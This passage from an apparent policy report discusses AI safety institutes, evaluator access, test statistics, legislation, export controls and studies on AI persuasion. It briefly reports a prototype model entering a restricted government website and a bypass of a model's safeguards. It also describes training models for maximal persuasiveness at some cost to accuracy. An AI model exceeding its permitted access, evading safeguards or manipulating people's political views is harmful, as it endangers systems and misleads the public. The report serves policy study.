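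Existing schemes offer only parts of this. In February 2026, OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which it checks the identity of cybersecurity researchers and lets those it trusts use more permissive models for defensive work. As Hurel and colleagues note, the programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation, so it wouldn't help someone who studies whether models deceive people. Some developers also give academics free model credits, which make black-box research cheaper but don't provide deeper access to the models. Company policies vary widely, and some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

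Even researchers who use only the public product may need legal protection. To test a safeguard, they often have to break the company's terms of use, and the company can respond by closing their accounts or threatening to sue. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to punish good-faith safety research in either of these ways. The RUSI report suggests adding this protection to evaluators' contracts, and a duty to report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours.

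Deciding what counts as good faith is difficult. A researcher who reports a weakness privately is an easy case, and so is someone who sells it to criminals. A researcher who publishes a working attack after the company has ignored several warnings is much harder to judge, and the company is a poor judge of its own conduct. A company's promise also covers only its own complaints and can't protect a researcher from prosecution, so full protection would require a change in the law.

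### How much a short test can show

Access can also be too brief, because the number of runs limits what testers can conclude.

If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing dangerous in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible after n runs with nothing dangerous. When n is large, this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

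If a behaviour does not appear in 100 test runs, its true rate could still be about 3%. Even a low rate matters because a popular model handles a huge number of requests. A test of 100 runs has a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but that behaviour would still appear about 100 times in every million uses.

AISI's Zero Energy test gives a rough idea of how much time and money more runs would take. The table estimates both for different numbers of clean runs, using GPT-6.2 Astra's typical figures of 15.4 hours and $168 a run.

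| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cost | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 | 6 days |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 | 64 days |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 | 193 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 | 5.3 years |

With the slower GPT-6 Astra, 100 runs would cost about $42,900 and take 178 days. Simpler tests, such as single questions about biology, take far less time, so hundreds of runs are practical. Repeated runs are least practical for long tasks in which the model acts on its own.

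For these tasks, money is often easier to find than time. A month is enough for 46 consecutive runs with GPT-6.2 Astra or 16 with GPT-6 Astra. If all were clean, the upper bounds would be about 6% and 17%. The institute could run many copies of the test at once, but it would need a separate simulated network for each and enough of the developer's computing power, which may be scarce just before a release. Staff also have to read the records to find out why a run failed, which takes more work as the number of runs grows.

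In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimated success rate of 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

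If the model had instead completed 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would run from about 21% to 40%. Ten times as many attempts would make the interval only about a third as wide, because precision improves with the square root of the number of attempts. AISI would have needed about 320 attempts to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. At the cost of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, that would be nearly $54,000 for one task and one model.

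AISI didn't need this precision to warn about the model. A single success proves that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker can usually try again. Even at a success rate of 7%, there is about an even chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. Small tests are therefore much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. They are also poor at ranking models, unless the difference in results is as large as the one between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

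Repeating a test can't solve every problem. If the simulated network has a fault that makes the attack easy, every run will contain it. A model that responds well to one request may respond badly to a slightly different one. When time is short, testers learn more from trying many tasks and approaches than from repeating the same one, even though this makes each estimate less precise. They also need time to give the model better tools and instructions, since it may fail only because they haven't yet found how to get the best from it.

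### Legal powers in Europe and Australia

The EU has the strongest legal powers of access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, or to check whether a company complies with the law when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code.

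The Act also makes companies evaluate their most powerful models themselves. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet this duty. Companies that sign it promise to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safeguards and parts of the model's inner workings where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that the code doesn't make clear how much access is enough. A company and an evaluator could therefore disagree about whether ten days with a black-box model satisfies it.

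Australia plans to go further than Britain, though it has not yet published a draft law. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would put mandatory duties on frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and use
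- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

The new regulator could impose "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise and leave enforcement to the regulator.

The plan followed an incident with an OpenAI model. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), a prototype got into a private part of an Australian government health website in June 2026. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Mandatory reporting is an obvious response to such a delay. The incident supports mandatory evaluation less directly, because the model was still in training and a test just before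 release would have come too late.

The announcement doesn't define which models the law would cover or give a starting date, and the duty to "allow" evaluation could mean anything from a few days of black-box testing to a full inspection. The rules would apply to companies that wish to operate in Australia, so, like the similar British proposal, they would have little force over a model that nobody offers in the country.

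### The American order of June 2026

The United States has kept access voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells several departments to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence from communications, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

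Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer pick these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of important services. The public release may come much later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered three days would still comply with the order.

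Section 3 bars using the order to require a licence or any other government permission before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by early August. AI agents had broken into companies' systems by then, but the government kept the tests voluntary.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both helps write the test and decides which models meet the threshold. Nobody outside can catch a mistake, which might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers can't see what the classified test measures, so they have less reason to volunteer. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so officials could favor companies they already know with early access to a powerful model, which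 is a commercial advantage.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. Universities or non-profits usually run these centres, and some already do secret work for the defence department. The centres would report whether a model was above or below the threshold, or that the result was undetermined, and the NSA would keep the final decision. The federation points out that the centres don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on money from the defence department, which the NSA is part of, so they would protect the tests from commercial pressure much better than from political pressure. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners, as proposed, would cost little and reveal no secrets, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

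A legal right to test helps most when a company refuses access, because the voluntary system has no remedy for a refusal. But a law can't easily force engineers to be helpful, and AISI benefited from tools and explanations that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to provide. The best arrangement is probably a legal minimum that guarantees a set number of days for testing and a version of the model without safeguards, with voluntary agreements for deeper access. The minimum would need to be specific, because a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to interpret a word like "sufficient" narrowly.

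### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

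Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The government seems to have acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a ban, arguing that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things without any special trick (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). It also said that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, AISI and others, and that nobody had found a complete way past them. As the earlier statistics suggest, even a long search that finds no such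 method can't prove that none exists. Anthropic doubted that any developer could currently make safeguards perfect.

The controls affected researchers abroad. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary committee says that Australian researchers and companies briefly lost access to the world's most advanced models, and warns that the next interruption could last longer. Its claim that Australia had no access to frontier AI is overstated, since Anthropic's older models and other developers' models were still available. But a researcher halfway through a study of Fable 5 couldn't have replaced it with another model.

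It is unclear whether foreign institutes also lost access. The directive covered all foreign nationals, so as worded it would have applied to testers in London or Canberra. But institutes often have separate arrangements from ordinary customers, and the US government could have made an exception for an allied government. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the ban, but if it then lost access, it couldn't have checked whether Anthropic's repairs worked.

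Legal powers of access in Europe or Australia would have helped little here. A company can't legally give a foreign regulator a model if American law forbids sharing it with foreigners. The regulator could fine the company or keep its product off the market, but it still couldn't test the model. An institute outside the United States therefore needs permission from the US government as well as from the developer. A standing exemption for the staff of allied institutes, agreed before the next emergency, would protect their work better than another memorandum with a company.

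## How work is divided between the institute and universities

An institute's main advantages over a university are access to unreleased models, secure facilities and direct contact with ministers. A university professor, however, can publish a finding that embarrasses the government, or spend ten years on a question that may lead nowhere. Universities already employ the psychologists, economists and lawyers whom an institute would have to recruit one at a time. They also have students, who do much of the research and may later work for institutes.

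Klyman, Bao and colleagues make a similar case in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). They think long projects often produce more innovation than the quick tests of companies rushing to market, and that academics could be a "more neutral arbiter" in AI policy debates. They wrote for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which could gain from the public money they recommend. The neutrality argument is also weaker for academics who rely on company grants or free use of a company's models.

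### The gap in computing power

Universities are furthest behind companies in computing power. Klyman and colleagues estimated in December 2024 that companies had over 1,000 times as much as universities and built models 50 times larger. Academics with any access to GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, typically had between one and eight. Meta announced it would buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300.

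*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training xAI's Grok-3, a frontier model of early 2025, took about 4.64 × 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, N of these chips would need 4.64 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × N) seconds to train the same model.

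| H100 chips | Who had them in 2023–24 | Time to train Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | An academic at the top of the typical range | 4,600 years |
| 384 | Harvard | 96 years |
| 10,000 | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, for academics across the country | 3.7 years |
| 100,000 | xAI | 4.4 months |

Companies have kept building since then, so a university working alone is probably further behind now. The Swiss figure suggests a national machine can close much of the gap, although academics have to share it.

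Researchers can study a frontier model without training one. Many tests need only the developer's public service, so researchers pay fees rather than buy chips. Research on a model's internals is harder. The largest open-weight model in the persuasion study, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion learned numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so most academics couldn't load the model without compressing it. Hackenburg and colleagues had access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol operates with government money.

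Klyman and colleagues want governments to pay for more shared machines of this kind. They also want universities to replace some small groups led by one professor with larger teams from several disciplines, as physicists have done at CERN. More computing power would make work on open-weight models much easier, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a closed model before release.

### Who should do which work

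These differences suggest that the institute should do work that needs an unreleased model, secret information or an answer by a fixed date, while universities should do work that can be made public and benefits from many independent attempts.

The institute should run urgent tests before release, because professors can't set aside their teaching whenever a company finishes a model, and doctoral students can't build a thesis on secret results. Academics can help earlier by writing the tests and showing how well human experts do on them. In its public trends report, AISI scores models' plans for chemistry and biology experiments against those of PhD-level experts, so it needs a supply of such experts.

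The rule is less decisive for the science of measurement, the study of whether a test measures what its designers intended and how far to trust the score. Academics can often do this research with last year's open-weight models, and statisticians and psychologists have studied the same questions about exams and surveys for decades. But an institute that tests models all year has more data and meets the practical problems first. For example, AISI's free tool optstop keeps running an evaluation where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. A university statistician could have written it, but an institute that pays for thousands of runs had more reason to. It makes sense for both to do this research, and for academics to check the institute's methods, since its own staff can't easily be impartial about them.

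Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. Basic theory in this field requires little computing power or confidential information, and a useful proof may take years. Nobody knows which approach will work, so several groups with different ideas have a better chance of success than one large government team. Mia Glaese of OpenAI made a similar argument in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". She was explaining her company's support for AISI's Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers and has academics on its advisory board. AISI seems to accept that universities should do much of this work. Its own staff are most useful at the end, for testing whether a theory holds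 for a frontier model.

Neither an institute nor a university can easily study AI's effects on people and society on its own. Such studies need engineers who can run many models at once, thousands of participants, and social scientists who know how to measure opinions. They also raise a political problem, because few voters would like a government body to learn in private how chatbots change people's political views. University partners, outside ethics committees and a promise to publish make the research easier to defend.

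### AISI's academic programme and Inspect

AISI lists "galvanising the wider research ecosystem" as one of its three main areas of effort. Its *Academic Engagement*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, sets out how academics can join its projects. An applicant sends a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal. Staff and the applicant then revise the idea until both want to pursue it. Projects usually last four to six months and end in something public, such as a joint paper, a dataset or open-source code. AISI decides case by case whether to contribute money or computing power.

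Early partners included Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on reducing deception in AI models, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). Researchers at Oxford helped with a survey of unlearning methods. A term of four to six months is suited to a survey or a new test but poorly suited to basic theory, and a doctoral student would need several such projects for a thesis.

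AISI also holds workshops and uses the discussions to publish "problem books", which are lists of research questions that the participants agreed were important. The first workshops took place at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference, and covered flaws in AI software, the risks of building models into other programs, and criminal use of open and closed models. Problem books let the institute tell academics what it needs to know with little effort. AISI used the one from DEF CON to choose topics for its joint projects, so the participants had some influence over what it supported afterwards.

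Inspect, AISI's free testing software, makes it easier to share tests. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of problems, a procedure that the model follows to solve them, and a scoring rule. The model is chosen separately, so a student can develop a test on a small open-weight model and send the file to the institute, where staff can run it on an unreleased model with few changes. If the institute improves the test, it can send back the new version without revealing anything about the model. The shared format also lets other people find faults in a test's design, although it doesn't prevent them.

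### The joint study of political persuasion

The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, used a method that moved from universities to the institute and back. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute had already measured how well AI-written messages change political opinions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), from Brigham Young University, found that interaction with a model was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. For the *Science* study, AISI and academics from Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then ran this kind of experiment with many more people and models.

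They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with a total of 76,977 British participants, some of whom may have been counted more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model that tried to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. A typical chat lasted nine minutes. The software randomly assigned each participant one of 19 models and one of eight strategies for the model to use, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. A control group had no persuasive conversation. They measured the AI's persuasiveness as the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' average ratings afterwards.

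Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a chat shifted them by 2.9 points more. The result from Brigham Young was different, perhaps because the new study was so much larger, though the two teams also used different models and issues in different countries. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained.

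Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times more computing power adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added only about 0.4 points.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign government wouldn't need a frontier model to be this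 persuasive, but it would need many conversations to train on.

Of the eight strategies, giving people facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it used this strategy, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims didn't seem to be the reason the strategy worked, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that models make more mistakes when they try to produce many claims quickly. An AI model did the fact-checking, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professionals on a sample of 198 messages.

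In the final manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues concede that their participants were a convenience sample. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made little difference. A larger doubt is whether people would argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes without being paid. The study is therefore better evidence about which techniques work best than about how many votes they would change.

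According to the list of contributions, Hackenburg, Ben Tappin of the LSE, David Rand of MIT and Christopher Summerfield conceived the study, and Luke Hewitt of Stanford helped them design the experiments. Hackenburg, Hewitt and AISI's Sid Black trained the models, and AISI's Ed Saunders and MIT's Hause Lin hosted them. Hackenburg, Tappin and Hewitt analysed the data, and Hackenburg and Tappin wrote the first draft. AISI's Catherine Fist supported the project, and Margetts helped to revise the paper. Ethics bodies at Oxford, MIT and AISI approved the study.

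People who worked only for AISI mostly did engineering and support, while academics had a large part in the design, statistics and writing. But the university's share is hard to separate from AISI's because two central figures belonged to both. Summerfield had posts at Oxford and AISI, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes Hackenburg as both an Oxford doctoral student and an AISI research scientist.

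The models were already available to the public, so the study depended little on the institute's special access. A well-funded group of universities could have done the same work. AISI's engineers and organisation made it easier, but that is a weaker reason to involve a government body than special access would have been.

Other researchers have since used the results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats facts as a main source of AI's persuasive power, and also cites supporting experiments in the US, Canada and Poland. AISI and its partners reused the strategy when they compared AI with human experts.

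### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments on whether skilled people could be as persuasive as AI models. The experiments involved 295 human persuaders and 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

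| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. The researchers then slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages to human length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The result also applies only to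 text chats in which nobody could paste in a prepared answer.

In the last experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When the team contacted the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on new donations. Hackenburg and colleagues had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. Still, it suggests that a single chat with an AI may do little to change someone's politics in the long run. The more important unknown is what happens when people talk to one every day.

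### Problems with joint research

Secrecy causes the most obvious conflict. Academics need to publish, while an institute has to protect companies' secrets, personal data and findings that could help a criminal. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and enough data to reproduce the results, but only 24 of the conversations. AISI's policy forbids sharing the rest because they often contain personal data and could be used to train a more persuasive model. The second danger is real, since the 2025 team built its reward model from conversations like these.

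The compromise seems sensible, but outsiders can only repeat the statistical analysis. They can't check whether the software counted the claims in each conversation properly. The institute could let a few vetted academics read the transcripts on a secure computer, much as it might give them tiered access to models. Joint projects, like tests for developers, also need an agreement on publication before they start. A fixed delay is reasonable, but an academic would be unwise to give the institute an open-ended right to refuse publication. The American centre suddenly stopped publishing model assessments, which shows how quickly the rules can change.

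Even with full data, other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment because the model has changed or is no longer available. For example, someone who repeated the test on the wrong one of the two GPT-4o versions could get a quite different answer. Tests on unreleased models are even harder to repeat, because outsiders never had access to the model.

One remedy is to include open-weight models, which anyone can keep. Twelve of the 13 models in the 2025 team's first experiment came from the open-weight Qwen and Llama families, so another group could repeat much of it. For closed models, the paper should at least give the exact version and settings. A second institute could repeat the most important tests before release, if the developer allowed it. This would check for mistakes without making anything public, though institutes that share software and methods might make the same ones.

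A government partner also influences which questions academics ask. AISI invited proposals on safeguards, safety cases and the science of evaluations. These topics offer little to someone who studies discrimination by AI systems, a subject the institute has since ruled out. This influence becomes a problem if the institute is the only source of money or computing power, because academics will then drift towards the current minister's priorities.

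Klyman and colleagues propose separate public funding for university research, and government partnerships that protect academic freedom. Independent money already helps in a small way. Tappin had support from the Leverhulme Trust, a private charity, during the 2025 study. Problem books could also help if they recorded the questions on which participants disagreed. A list of agreed priorities tends to leave out unusual ideas that only one participant believes in, and universities are supposed to be good at developing such ideas.

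Academics who depend on the institute for access may also hesitate to criticise it. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2026 paper had posts at AISI, which also supported the work, and they declared no competing interests. Although the institute has nothing to sell, it has some interest in alarming results, because a government that fears AI is more likely to pay for an institute. There is little sign that this interest affected the persuasion studies. The team registered its main experiments in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, and published the follow-up even though it made the headline finding much less frightening.

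Relying on such good behaviour every time would be risky. A contract can give academic partners the right to publish criticism without losing access. Papers should state which results needed the institute's permission. Universities also need some researchers who have never worked with the institute and don't hope to, because they can say that a test is bad without worrying about their next project.

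## Where the institute is housed and how independent it is

The ministry, agency or university that houses an institute largely determines who appoints the director, which rules govern hiring and spending, who can withhold a report, and how easily academics can take part. Because the institute's staff answer to this host, they risk more by criticising the institute than an outside academic, who may lose access to it.

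### Six kinds of host

The table gives the usual consequences of each kind of host, though a law or contract can change any of them.

| Host | Example | Who chooses the head | Hiring and spending rules | Who can hold back a report | Ties to universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in central government | United Kingdom | Senior officials and ministers | Civil service | Ministers | Through grants and secondments |
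| Standards agency | United States | The parent department and, in practice, the White House | Federal government | The agency, its department or the White House | Through grants and joint projects |
| University | Singapore | The university, usually with its funder's agreement | University | The university, or the funder if the contract allows it | Direct, because the staff are colleagues |
| Public research institute | South Korea | The institute's management, under a ministry | Research institute | The management or the ministry | Fairly close |
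| Hub with partners | India | The ministry that runs the hub | Different for each partner | The ministry for joint work, each partner for its own | Built into the design |
| Federation of existing bodies | France | Each member keeps its own head | Different for each member | The coordinating office for joint work, each member for its own | Through members that do research |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is described on its website as a directorate, which is a division of a ministry with no legal existence of its own. Its staff can brief a minister at short notice and work closely with the intelligence agencies. But ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament, as they did in 2025 when they ruled out work on bias.

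The American centre is part of NIST, a standards agency. Companies are used to working with NIST's scientists and have little reason to fear them, since NIST doesn't regulate. A host agency also tends to steer an institute towards its own speciality. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the centre should focus on standards because that is "what NIST is really good at", MeriTalk reports. Standards often take years to negotiate, whereas a pre-release test may have to be finished in weeks, and an agency that values standards work may neglect testing.

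NIST is in turn part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers think this may conflict with safety and have discussed moving the centre to another department. The Department of Energy has expertise in national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the Department of War has expertise in military use. Each would bring its own bias. For example, the Department of War wants to use the models the centre would be testing.

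Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had been operating for nearly two years, so the institute began with an existing research group. It also works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Professors and students can easily join its projects, and academic freedom gives its researchers some protection if they publish unwelcome findings. However, a university has more difficulty handling state secrets and has no authority over ministries. This form seems best for a country that mainly wants research and shared testing methods.

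South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory that already had engineers, computers and administrators. ETRI also develops AI technology, so the safety institute may have to evaluate technology that its colleagues helped to build.

India's institute is a small hub within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and gives much of the work to partners such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. This lets it draw on experts in many languages and subjects, but the partners have their own priorities and may not be free when a developer offers access to a model for ten days. Some partners are technology companies, which shouldn't have the final say on tests of their own products.

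France formed INESIA by linking four existing bodies, without creating a new legal one: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a state team of data scientists who study digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly coordinate them. This kind of arrangement is quick to set up, and a minister would find it harder to silence four established bodies than one new one. But a developer would probably prefer one security agreement to four, and it may be unclear which member is responsible when a test goes wrong.

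Canada's institute combines an office in a ministry with a research programme run through CIFAR, a research organisation. The institutes in all these countries depend on public money, so none is fully independent of its government, wherever it is housed.

### Britain's move to the centre

After Burnham abolished the science and technology department in July 2026, responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reports that AISI is specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister directly.

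The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads. The taskforce's job is to spread the use of AI and help the economy grow. AISI's staff therefore work beside people who want the country to quickly adopt the technology that AISI warns about. They also did so in the old department, which promoted the AI industry, but both AISI and anyone who wants to soften its warnings are now closer to the prime minister.

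Most of the criticism was about disruption. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, calls the decision "a big mistake". The article also cites research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, on an earlier British super-ministry, where large economic sectors crowded out smaller ones. AISI avoided that risk because it did not move to the enlarged business ministry, which took over most of the old department's science and technology work.

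Hogarth's comment is also a small piece of evidence about AISI's independence. A chair from outside the civil service can publicly criticise the prime minister's reorganisation, which few civil servants could do.

AISI's closest personal link to the prime minister has become weaker since the move. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung was to give up her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. She was to become AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser, who may not come from AISI. Influence that depends on one person holding two jobs can disappear when that person leaves, which is one argument for giving the whole institute a place near the prime minister.

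### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the American centre in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was thought to be part of the reason. Someone who has worked for a developer has a conflict of interest when testing its models, but the normal remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the former employer.

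Chris Fall, who had held senior posts in the Department of Energy, took over the same month. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. In June, the month of the dispute over Mythos and Fable, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

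Fall resigned in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that the department didn't explain his departure. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that an unnamed official said the appointment had been interim from the start. That may be true, but nobody seems to have made that clear when he was appointed. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but still hadn't done so in November.

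On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Nobody from the centre was on the list. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so any power over other agencies comes from the president.

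Eight days later the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA's account of the story, it came from an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around the time Burns lost his job.

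In November two former government officials, also anonymous, gave a slightly different account in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). They said the administration had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. In both accounts control was moving towards the president's staff, but the first described a planned transfer of three people and the second an informal request. It isn't clear from either account who can now approve a test or stop a report.

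The informality is a problem in itself. Raman is formally in charge, and Congress can call him to explain what the centre does. But if the real instructions come from the White House, he may be unable to explain them, and presidents often resist letting their advisers testify.

### Whether closeness to power brings influence

Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thought that choosing intelligence and defence officials for the Super Intelligence Force made model safety look like a matter for secrecy and presidential discretion, and sidelined privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

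The handling of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable is the best available test of these views. The Commerce Department formally imposed the export controls in June, but the centre's place inside that department made little difference. Transformer, drawing partly on Politico's reporting, describes a struggle among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several presidential aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the controls were in force. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

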